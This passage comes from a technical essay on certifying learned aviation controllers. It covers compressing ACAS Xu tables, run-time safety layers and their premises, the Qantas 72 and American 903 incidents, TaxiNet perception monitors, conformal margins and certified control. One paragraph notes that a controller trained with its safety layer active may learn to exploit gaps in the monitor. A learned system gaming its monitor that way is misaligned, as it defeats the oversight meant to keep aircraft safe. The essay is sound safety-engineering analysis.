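| Plain list of advisories, one byte each | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues describe the totals as reductions of almost a thousandfold and more than tenfold, but their baseline is a 4-gibibyte table for ACAS Xu, and the tables for HCAS and VCAS are much smaller. Since these networks only pick an advisory and don't estimate scores, a fairer comparison is with a plain list of the best advisory at each grid point. An entry's position in the list identifies its grid point, so one byte per entry is more than enough. The list gives the same answers as the safety net and network together, and uses less memory for both systems.

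The team estimates that a better storage format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB, but packing the plain list into half a byte per entry would reduce the list to about 17 MiB. Each exception has to record its position as well as its advisory, which takes 17 bytes even in the better format. Even a network that took up no memory would therefore save memory over the packed list only if fewer than about 3% of the points were exceptions. A network could save more on the full ACAS Xu grid, which would have roughly 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, but nobody has yet shown how many exceptions it would leave.

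### Between the grid points

The two studies prove different things. Suppose the table advises "weak left" when the intruder is 5,000 feet away and when it is 6,000 feet away. A network could match the table at both distances but advise "clear of conflict" at 5,500. Checking only the grid points would miss this, but checking the whole box would catch it and put the box in the safety net.

The 2026 system avoids the problem by rounding every measurement to the nearest grid point before consulting the safety net or the network. A reading of 5,400 feet becomes 5,000, so the network never receives an unchecked input. The guarantee then covers every flight situation, but only in the sense that the system gives the table's advice for a nearby one.

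Rounding to a nearby point can still move the intruder's position some distance. HCAS has 41 bearings for the full circle, or about one every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which is about 3,900 feet sideways for an intruder 50,000 feet away. The team leaves extending the guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

The check also has to hold on the aircraft's computer, where different rounding could reverse the order of two nearly tied outputs. Because the list of points is finite, engineers can repeat the check on the final hardware. At the speeds measured on a workstation, running the networks on every HCAS point would take about 45 seconds, and on every VCAS point about half an hour.

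### Storing the decisions exactly

Average agreement can hide where a network goes wrong. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, one for each previous advisory, with the tables. They separated the states where the table gives "clear of conflict" from those where it calls for a turn.

| Previous advisory | Agreement where no action is needed | Agreement where a turn is needed |
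|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| Weak left | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| Weak right | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| Strong left | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| Strong right | 98.22% | 59.87% |

If nine states in ten needed no action, the first network would still match the table about 94% of the time overall. The low figures count every mismatch equally, so a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as much as a turn in the wrong direction. They may also overstate the damage done by compression, since some of the gap may come from changes to the table. Julian and colleagues designed these networks for a prototype table with 120 million states in all, while each of the five tables in this comparison has about 90 million. Their earlier single network matched 90–94% of the turn advisories in its own table.

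Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the network with a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no tests that leads to a decision. Suppose a 16-entry table lists the action for every combination of four conditions: whether the intruder is at the same altitude, near, fast, and on the left. The aircraft should turn away from an intruder at the same altitude that is near or fast, and otherwise do nothing. A diagram with four tests can reproduce the whole table. It checks altitude first, and a "no" settles eight entries. After a "yes", it checks whether the intruder is near and, if not, whether it is fast. A "yes" to either leads to the same final test, which picks a right turn for an intruder on the left and a left turn otherwise.

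A decision diagram saves space by leaving out tests that make no difference and storing repeated parts once. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) notes that, for a fixed order of tests, each table has only one such diagram. Two teams using the same order can therefore compress a table independently and compare the results directly.

An ACAS Xu table has six inputs, which the researchers wrote as 30 binary digits in Gray code, where neighbouring values differ in only one digit. For example, 3 and 4 are 011 and 100 in ordinary binary, which differ in all three digits, but 010 and 110 in Gray code. Neighbouring states usually need the same advisory, so Gray code gives the diagram more repeated parts to share. The order of the tests had an even larger effect on its size. For the table used after a strong right turn, a better order cut the diagram from 902,180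 tests to 483,638.

The team built a separate yes-or-no diagram for each advisory and checked that exactly one returns "yes" for each state. They could then leave out the largest diagram, because its advisory applies whenever all the others return "no". A program turned the remaining diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code. That is too much to review by hand, but the team ran the code on every entry in the tables and found no differences.

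The compiled code for each table takes between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, compared with 944 megabytes for the table itself. The code for all five tables fits in about 12 megabytes. The approximate decision trees that Julian and colleagues tried on the prototype table did much worse, still choosing the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states at sizes up to 100 megabytes.

The diagrams are also fast. On a BeagleBone Green, a small single-board computer, the average decision took 7.4 microseconds with a diagram and 514 microseconds with a network. The slowest decision took 5.8 milliseconds with a diagram and 16.4 milliseconds with a network. On a programmable chip, the diagram's slowest decision took only 2.2 microseconds. For a single intruder, even the network is fast enough for a system that updates once a second.

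Verification also becomes easier. To check a property, a computer combines the diagram with a second one that describes forbidden behaviour. Any state that satisfies both is a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds for the entire table. The properties can compare inputs with each other. For example, the researchers proved that a distant intruder directly behind the aircraft, flying in the same direction and no faster, never triggers a turn.

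### What the diagram leaves out

The diagram reproduces the table's choice exactly but discards the costs behind it, which accounts for much of the compression. The table uses about ten bytes per state, enough for five two-byte costs, while a list of the best advisories would need only three bits per state, or about 34 megabytes. The diagram is 12 times smaller than that list and about 340 times smaller than the full table.

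With one intruder at a known position, the missing costs make no difference, because ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point. They matter once the system has to combine answers. In the earlier toy example with uncertain sensors, a diagram would give "climb" for one possible position and "descend" for the other. Voting between them could not select waiting, which has the lowest expected cost.

The same problem arises with several intruders, since ACAS X compares the costs of each advisory across all of them. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't do this, and estimate that adding the costs would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams much larger. Without stored costs, a system also can't add online costs, such as the penalty for an early reversal, or average between grid points, as the vertical version of ACAS X does.

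These are also the situations in which speed matters most. Julian and colleagues say the system may have to consider several possible positions for each of 30 intruders, which requires hundreds of evaluations a second. Five hundred runs of the network on the BeagleBone would take about a quarter of a second. The diagram would be far faster but would not produce the numbers needed.

### When a network is worth keeping

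A network that estimates costs can do things these diagrams can't, which is the best reason to keep one. That reason doesn't apply to the networks in the 2026 safety nets, because they learned only which advisory is best. If the system needs only the best advisory, and an exact diagram or a plain list fits in memory, a network adds training and verification work for little benefit.

Even a network that estimates costs may not preserve the differences between them. Julian and colleagues found that their training method had encouraged their networks to exaggerate the gap between the best advisory's cost and the others. As a result, adding online costs to the networks' outputs changed the advice less often than adding them to the table's costs. They reduced the problem by including the online costs when they worked out which advisory the network should prefer.

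A safety net doesn't remove this weakness, because it compares advisories for one intruder at a time. Suppose the network and the table agree on the best advisory for each of two intruders, but the network underestimates how bad one of those advisories is for the other intruder. The combined choice can then be wrong even though both advisories passed the check. A guarantee for several intruders would need limits on the error in every cost the network estimates.

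Another possible reason to keep a network is that its output varies smoothly between grid points, which may have helped it perform slightly better than the table in simulation. The 2026 system loses this advantage because it rounds every input to the grid. It also corrects the network even where the network's advice might have been better than the table's.

### Errors in the table

Christensen and colleagues describe their safety nets as giving "100% correct" outputs, where "correct" means matching the table. If the table's designers chose a bad penalty or left a type of encounter out of the model, a safety net and a decision diagram will both reproduce the resulting flaws. Perotto (2024), in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, criticises the table for forcing continuous measurements onto a grid and for modelling only one intruder at a time, and any exact copy will have the same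 problems.

Boniol and colleagues used the diagrams to check the ten Reluplex properties. Four failed on at least one of the five tables, and each counterexample was a real table entry. Not all of these failures show that the tables are unsafe. Two of the failed properties originally concerned the score for "clear of conflict", which a diagram doesn't store, so the test can't have used the original wording. The other two hold when no advisory is in force and fail only after certain turn advisories. The Reluplex team had checked only some of the networks, so its proofs may not have covered those cases.

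In one case, Reluplex had found a network that broke a rule about what may follow a "weak left" advisory. The corresponding table never breaks that rule, so a safety net would correct the network. But when the table itself breaks a property, a safety net would preserve the violation, and could introduce one where the network had satisfied the property. Someone who knows the aircraft and its traffic would have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

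## The argument for certifying the whole by its safety layer

A safety net needs a reference table to copy, and most learned controllers have none. Nobody can list the right motor command for every image a drone's camera might record. For such controllers, the case for approval has to rest on the safety layer. It has six premises:

1. Engineers can state the hazard in quantities that the monitor measures.
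2. The measurements are right.
3. The model behind the design bounds what the system and its surroundings can do.
4. The backup controller can recover from every state in which the switch leaves the learned controller in charge.
5. Engineers have assured the layer to the level that the hazard demands, and the layer does not fail together with the learned controller.
6. The layer's interventions cause no new hazard.

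If these premises hold, the layer prevents the hazard whatever the learned controller does, so the controller needs less assurance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers can then change the controller without repeating the layer's proof. But several of these premises have already failed on aircraft in service that had no learned software.

### Monitoring the right quantity

A monitor checks only the property its designers chose, so it can work perfectly and still miss the hazard. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the example of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its four engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer was calculating the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching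 the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the designers had programmed the aircraft to disregard that warning unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms.

Littlewood and Rushby propose monitoring properties taken from the aircraft's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe to fly, instead of component requirements. Component requirements describe tasks, such as sending a command to a pump, and every component can meet its requirements while the aircraft gets into danger. For the A340, they suggest monitoring the distribution of fuel among the tanks. This would have triggered an alarm much earlier, and they expect it to cause few false alarms.

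Certifying the whole system by its safety layer works for hazards that designers can express as distances, speeds or fuel levels, but not for those that only learned perception can recognise, such as a pedestrian in a camera image. A proof of the monitor's code also cannot establish that the property it checks matches the hazard. Littlewood and Rushby treat that match as a question of reliability, because a property can indicate a hazard well in some situations and poorly in others.

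### Qantas Flight 72

The second premise failed on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. The pilots and autopilot corresponded to the learned controller. The safety layer was the envelope protection, software that pushes the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large. Beyond a certain angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

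The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported its investigation of the accident in *In-flight upset* (2011). The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send brief false readings marked as valid. In many of them, the unit had labelled the value of one quantity as another. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the nose down, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but this had no effect for about two seconds. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

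The other two units worked normally throughout, so the computers had enough information to reject the false readings. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the median of the three, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the error lasted more than one second, they stopped using that unit. These rules could handle a single brief spike or a lasting error. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used the next readings from units 1 and 2 without first comparing them with unit 3.

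On Flight 72, a second spike was present at that moment. In the manufacturer's reconstruction, unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave the correct 2.3, so the computers used an angle of about 26 degrees. This triggered two protections, one against stalling and one against a tendency to pitch up at high speed. Together they moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees.

The usual defence of the second premise is to install several sensors. Flight 72 had three, and the flaw was in the logic that combined them. On a test flight in December 1991, an earlier version of that logic had rejected a correct reading because the other two were temporarily wrong. The designers added the 1.2-second rule to fix this, but the rule introduced the later flaw, and none of their reviews, simulations or tests revealed it. Their safety assessment did list the outcome, a "pitch-down command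 on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". The only cause it listed was two units giving false readings at once, with a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A stronger defence is to prove properties of the combining logic, which is small enough to verify. The ATSB concluded that a systematic check of every type of input, in every mode and at every transition between modes, would probably have exposed the flaw. Engineers could also prove that if two units are right, no pattern of errors in the third can move the result outside the range of the two correct readings. The median has this property. For example, the median of 50.6, 2.3 and 2.3 is 2.3. The A330 used the median for most quantities, but its designers averaged the readings of two angle-of-attack sensors instead because of where the sensors were positioned. Even with the median, the guarantee assumes that only one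 unit is wrong at a time.

### What the model and the backup must cover

The third premise fails when the real system departs from the model, as it did for the robot whose weak brakes let it hit the wall. Assumptions about other vehicles are harder to defend. In one proof by Slagel and colleagues, a follower drone must stay a set distance behind a leader. The proof assumes that the leader never flies below a minimum speed, and the backup controller slows the follower only to that speed. If the minimum is 5 metres per second and the leader stops 50 metres ahead, the follower would reach it within ten seconds, even with the backup controller working as designed.

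A defender can reply that these assumptions are still easier to check than a network. Engineers can measure how hard a motor accelerates or how well brakes work in the rain, and the results stay valid for every later version of the learned controller. They can also widen a doubtful bound, for example by assuming that the leader may stop at any moment. The follower would then need a larger gap and a backup controller that can also stop.

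The fourth premise is easiest to satisfy when the system has a safe state to go to. A nuclear reactor can shut down and stay shut down, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. As Littlewood and Rushby explain, a monitor that disconnects a faulty function turns a malfunction into a loss of that function, which may also be dangerous, so some larger system has to take over. Even if a backup controller keeps the aircraft circling safely, the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel. The argument therefore has to include whatever lands the aircraft, such as a pilot or an assured automatic landing system.

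Another difficulty is that a system may be able to recover from each of two hazards alone but not from both at once. If a car has a wall ahead and a lorry close behind, braking would avoid the wall and keeping speed would avoid the lorry, but no single action would avoid both. Two safety layers proved correct separately could both approve this state. Engineers can avoid this by computing one recoverable set for all the safety rules together, which is how Hobbs and colleagues define the set. But each hazard may add variables, and the grid method can handle only about six.

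### When probabilities can be multiplied

Nobody can be certain that a safety layer has no faults, so the fifth premise needs numbers. A demand is a situation in which the system must act to prevent an accident, and a channel is a separate part of the system that can prevent it. Multiplying the failure rates of two channels underestimates how often both fail if they tend to fail on the same demands, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. If 1% of demands are hard, and each channel independently fails in a tenth of the hard ones and never in the rest, then each fails once in 1,000 demands. Both fail together once in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate given by multiplication.

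Littlewood and Rushby identified a case in which multiplication is justified. Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. Its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The second system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

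Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail dangerously, however long it operates. Whether the simple channel is perfect depends on its design and is the same for every demand. A failure of the complex channel on one particular demand therefore doesn't change the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, then

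$$P(\text{both fail on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

This is an upper bound because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Hard situations therefore can't make the result worse than the bound.

The bound treats both probabilities as known. In practice assessors have to estimate them, and a single mistake can affect both estimates, for instance if both channels implement the same wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of failures with a common cause. In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and the simple channel has a 1% chance of being imperfect:

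$$C + p_A p_B = 10^{-5} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

Improving the channels soon stops helping. If p_A and p_B both fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵.

#### The version for aircraft

A function such as flight control runs continuously, so for monitored aircraft systems Littlewood and Rushby work with rates. Let F be the rate at which the complex function would violate a safety rule, p the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting violations, and M the rate of undetected failures caused by shared parts such as sensors. Then

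$$\text{rate of undetected violations} \le M + F \times p.$$

This could close the gap that testing leaves. Ten failure-free years for Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft would support an F of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻³ a modest and plausible value for p. The product of F and p is then 10⁻⁹ per hour, the target for catastrophic failures.

A fault in the shared parts can still make the whole system miss its target. Flight 72 was the only accident of its kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If sensor faults with catastrophic effects were that frequent, their rate would be 36 times the target, however good the monitor. Copies of a layer also do not protect against a flaw in its design. After the first pitch-down on Flight 72, the system's fault detection transferred control of the elevators to a second computer.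 That computer processed the readings in the same way, and less than three minutes later it pitched the aircraft down again.

The value of p is the least certain part of the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ as credible, but they conceded in 2012 that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. If final testing reveals even one fault, the claim of perfection fails, and they say the developers must replace the whole channel. A rate calculated this way also has an unusual meaning, because if p is 10⁻³, there is a 99.9% chance that no aircraft in the fleet has a faulty monitor and a 0.1% chance that all of them have the same fault.

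Training can also link the two parts. A controller trained with the layer on can earn reward for anything the monitor lets through, so it may learn to exploit a gap in the monitor. An imperfect monitor would then make violations by the controller more likely. Developers should therefore estimate F for the finished controller without crediting it for the layer's help. They can run it in simulation with the layer off, or count every intervention in flight as a violation.

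### When the intervention causes the harm

Littlewood and Rushby treat false activation separately, with a formula of the same form. Their upper bound on the rate of false activations is the sum of two terms. The first covers shared parts. The second is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false activations, multiplied by the rate at which such a monitor would produce them. Missed dangers matter only when the complex function misbehaves, which should be rare, but a false activation can happen at any time.

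The requirement can therefore be much stricter. If a false alarm would have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of this kind of imperfection may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Testing can relax this requirement. If tests support a rate of one false alarm in 1,000 hours even for an imperfect monitor, a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³ is enough to give one false alarm in a million hours.

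An average false-alarm rate doesn't show when the false alarms will come. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. An onboard monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays temporarily went blank.

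The monitor had followed its specification, so proving its code correct would not have prevented this. Thresholds chosen for normal flight make false alarms more likely in emergencies, when an intervention can do the most damage. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution in this case. They suggest alternatives such as a more fault-tolerant data connection, or checksums that detect corrupted data without judging whether the values are plausible.

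Where a monitor makes sense, designers can limit the harm from a false activation. On Flight 72, the two protections could move the elevators by at most about 10 degrees combined, and the aircraft lost 690 feet in the first upset. Near the ground they could do less. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the other protection was inactive at low speed or with the flaps or landing gear extended. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft descended less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

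The ATSB therefore considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft, and classed the effect as hazardous, one level below catastrophic. One such event in 28 million hours was within the accepted range for that class. The protection system had met its numerical safety target even though it injured at least 119 people, but the manufacturer still redesigned the logic. Limiting how hard a protection system can push on the elevators may also leave it unable to prevent a real stall.

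Pilots can sometimes disable a layer that acts on bad data, but only if they know what to switch off. The crew of Flight 72 had two minutes before the first pitch-down, but no message or procedure called for turning off the faulty unit's air data. In December 2008, a unit on another Qantas A330 failed the same way. The manufacturer had issued a procedure by then, and the crew switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a pitch-down.

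### How much assurance the learned controller still needs

Even if all six premises are well supported, the risk depends on how often the learned controller needs the layer to intervene. The accident rate is the number of these demands per hour multiplied by the probability that the layer fails on each demand. The table shows the result for a layer that fails once in 100,000 demands.

| Demands on the layer | Failures per hour |
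|---|---|
| 10 per hour | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 per hour | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁹ |

The same layer could be good enough for a catastrophic hazard with one learned controller and 100,000 times too weak with another. A controller that came to depend on its layer during training could be worse than the one in the top row. The argument therefore still requires some assurance of the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system's safety but does not replace the need for some confidence in the learned controller.

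To reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with this layer, a developer still has to show that the learned controller creates no more than one demand in 10,000 hours. By the 3/N bound, this takes about 30,000 hours without a demand, instead of 3 billion without a failure. Ten aircraft flying 3,000 hours each could do this in a year.

Developers can count every intervention as a demand, including unnecessary ones. This makes the estimate pessimistic, but they don't have to judge which interventions prevented an accident. They also have to look for dangerous situations that the monitor missed, since these produce no intervention to count. After retraining the controller, they have to start the 30,000 hours again, because the new controller may need the layer more often.

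## Learned parts that no simple check covers

Developers can count the demands on a safety layer only if its monitor can recognise them. The monitors described so far get their measurements from conventional sensors, and engineers know fairly well how those fail. Many learned systems have to extract the same information from a camera image. If the system estimates that an aircraft is two metres right of the centreline, a safety layer can easily check whether a left turn is safe from that position, but it can't easily check whether the estimate is correct.

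TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft on the ground, is a small example of the problem. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway, and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A hand-written controller then steers towards the line. One version of the network takes images of 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, which is 216,000 numbers, and nobody can write a rule for which combinations mean "two metres to the right". Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath point out in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that such networks learn from labelled examples without formal requirements, so a proof has no specification to work from. If the network places the aircraft on the wrong side of the line, the controller steers it further away, and a safety filter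 that used the same estimate would allow the command.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds and started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line within ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, every run succeeded, so the failures came from the network's estimates rather than the steering.

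The network did badly in dim morning light and where a crossing runway hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. Switching off shadows in the simulator eliminated the afternoon problem.

### Monitors for a camera-guided aircraft

One way to address this is to measure the position a second time by other means. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration of this approach that Collins Aerospace and its partners built on Boeing's taxiing platform. The design follows the ASTM standard for run-time assurance and has three monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline and a fourth that checks the network's input. The last column below is inferred from the design and does not report test results.

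| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up GPS velocity over time | Normally | A small, steady velocity error |
| Computer vision | Finds the line by detecting edges and patterns | If GPS is missing or less accurate | A wrong line, or poor light that also misleads the network |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | If the other two are unavailable | A wrong starting position, or drift |
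| Confidence | Judges whether the image resembles the training data | To recover after an intervention | A familiar-looking image that the network misreads |

A selector picks the position monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would come to rest and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This helps avoid unnecessary stops, which are a hazard on a runway. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that both meet their specifications.

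To test the design, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but Cofer reports no failure rate.

The four monitors are not fully independent. The vision monitor and the network both use camera images, so a crossing runway that hides the centreline can make both fail. The vision monitor's estimate also resets the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of those two estimates, so a single misread line could cause errors in all three. Position estimates can also drift. Over half a minute, a sideways velocity error of 0.1 metres per second adds up to 3 metres, and an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared adds up to 4.5 metres.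 None of the four monitors checks for a vehicle parked on the centreline.

A monitor can be less precise than the component it guards. This is the best answer to the objection that if GPS is good enough to catch the network's mistakes, the aircraft could perhaps steer by GPS and not need the network. Suppose the aircraft may stray 8 metres from the line and the monitor's error is at most 3 metres. The monitor then has to intervene when its own reading reaches 5 metres, and a network that stays within 1.5 metres will rarely trigger it. A narrow taxiway may not have room for such a margin. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can really define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing they can, because GPS supplies the position the monitor needs, but no comparable service reports where pedestrians are.

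### What error rates can and cannot support

If no second sensor is available, engineers can measure how often the network is wrong and calculate the consequences. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this for TaxiNet with 11,108 labelled images. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, and counted how often the network reported each band when another was true. The resulting table of error rates replaces both the camera and the network in the analysis.

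They also added a run-time guard, which uses a set of rules to check for values inside the network that tend to accompany a misreading. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after a fixed number of failures. The check passed 82.1% of the images.

| True position | Images | Correct band, no guard | Read as centred, no guard | Correct band, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
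| Far left (4.8 to 8 m) | 398 | 25% | 38% | 30% |
| Left (1.6 to 4.8 m) | 2,693 | 37% | 63% | 44% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | 84% | 91% |
| Right (1.6 to 4.8 m) | 3,304 | 66% | 34% | 63% |
| Far right (4.8 to 8 m) | 629 | 36% | 24% | 42% |

The network is least accurate away from the centre, where mistakes are most dangerous. If it classifies an aircraft in the far left band as centred, the controller's position estimate is off by at least 3.2 metres. Păsăreanu and colleagues think the network is most accurate at the centre because most of the training images came from aircraft following the line.

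A program called a probabilistic model checker combines these rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. The first steps can be worked out by hand. An aircraft starts on the line, heading straight. In 26.6% of cases, a misreading makes the controller turn it right, and the model then places it right of the line and heading right. From there, a second misreading has a 3.7% chance of turning it right again, past the permitted 35 degrees. The chance of passing the limit this way within two decisions is therefore about 1%. The guard reduces it to about 0.4%.

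The calculation treats misreadings as independent, but a shadow that makes the network misread one image will probably make it misread the next. After one wrong turn, the chance of another could be much higher than 3.7%. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are independent samples from conditions that stay the same. They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but could not get beyond four time steps within two hours of computing.

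Later work has tried to loosen these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses the same task scenario by scenario, so that one set of error rates doesn't have to describe every kind of weather. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead derives what must be true of the network for the aircraft to stay safe. The verification in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) relies on a trained model of the surroundings, so someone must also establish that this second learned component is faithful enough.

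#### Margins from calibration images

Conformal prediction gives a statistical bound on the network's error for each image. Engineers run the finished network on labelled images it has not seen, measure its errors, and choose a margin that covers, say, 95% of them. The system then outputs every position within that margin of the network's estimate, and a shield can allow only actions that are safe for all of those positions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies this to simulated taxiing with 15 combinations of position and heading.

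The bound doesn't depend on how the network works, but 95% is a weak guarantee for a controller. At ten images a second, the true position would fall outside the margin once every two seconds on average. To reduce that rate to one image in a billion, engineers would need about a billion labelled images. For much the same reason, they can't prove by testing that catastrophic failures are rare enough.

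The 95% is also an average. If most of the calibration images show an aircraft near the centreline, the margin can hold 95% of the time overall but fail most of the time at the runway's edge. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses separate bounds for different states. That suits an offline proof, where the analyst knows the true state, but in operation the system would have to choose a bound using the position estimate that is in doubt.

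Distribution shift is the most serious problem for the margin, which is valid only if new images resemble the calibration images. If the network that had seen only mornings had been given a margin calibrated on mornings, the claimed 95% coverage would have had no basis at four in the afternoon. Engineers can limit operation to conditions they have sampled, but they must first think of which conditions to sample. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann examined a training set of ordinary runs that all began at one end of the runway. That set would not cover an aircraft that joined the runway halfway along.

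The monitor by He and Schumann chooses between two networks. One has a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other does better there but makes large errors far from the centreline on the opposite side. The monitor selects whichever network did better in simulation under similar conditions, or an assured fallback if neither is good enough. This recovers some performance, but the monitor does not have access to the true position, so its choice can also be based on a wrong reading.

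### Certified control

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose in *Certified Control* that the learned controller should prove to the monitor that each action is safe. They argue that a self-driving car's monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and catch real dangers, but that a conventional monitor with its own perception can't do all three.

Snow makes it hard for a simple monitor to detect obstacles with a car's lidar, because some of the laser pulses bounce off snowflakes. The monitor could brake if 10% of the lidar points are too close, but a motorcycle might account for less than 10% of the points, and heavy snow might account for more. Telling the two apart would require a sophisticated filter, so the monitor would no longer be simple.

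In certified control, the main controller does the filtering and hands the monitor a certificate. This contains the proposed action, such as driving on, and a selection of lidar points as evidence that the road is clear. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can leave points out but can't invent them. The monitor makes three checks:

1. Every point is farther away than the car's stopping distance.
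2. The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points are smaller than a set limit.

Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If the gaps between points are at most 10 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high, no object both wider and taller than that can be standing within the stopping distance. If the controller wrongly discards the points on a fallen branch, it leaves a hole in the pattern, and the monitor rejects the certificate. The monitor can check the points with very simple software, even if the controller needs complex software to find them.

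The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the controller functions that produced the certificate had 2,162, mostly in libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. In tests on a one-tenth-scale car, the monitor accepted certificates when confetti stood in for snow and rejected them when the controller had filtered out thin cables.

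The guarantee covers only what the certificate can express. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole. A fault in the controller can also produce a bad certificate on an empty road and make the car brake unnecessarily. The approach suits controllers whose designers can explain what evidence justifies an action. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands produces no such evidence.

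Certificates are also better at confirming detections than at revealing missed objects. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applies them to three German shunting signs. One means stop and the other two allow the train to pass. Each shows a pair of half-discs at a different angle. A network finds and names the sign, and the monitor uses ordinary image processing to check for two similar shapes at the angle expected for that sign. On 28,283 artificial images, the monitor cut the smallest network's false detections from 4,597 to 2, but the share of signs detected also fell, from 58% to 50%.

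That is a good exchange for a sign that lets the train go, where a false detection is the danger. It does not protect against missing a stop sign, because the monitor only checks signs that the network has detected. The lidar certificate avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the road is clear. Roßbach and Leuschel rely on other measures for missed signs, and they had not yet verified the monitor itself. Their test images came from a small number of sign pictures pasted onto railway scenes, so performance on a real line is unknown.

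### Rules, neighbours and new versions

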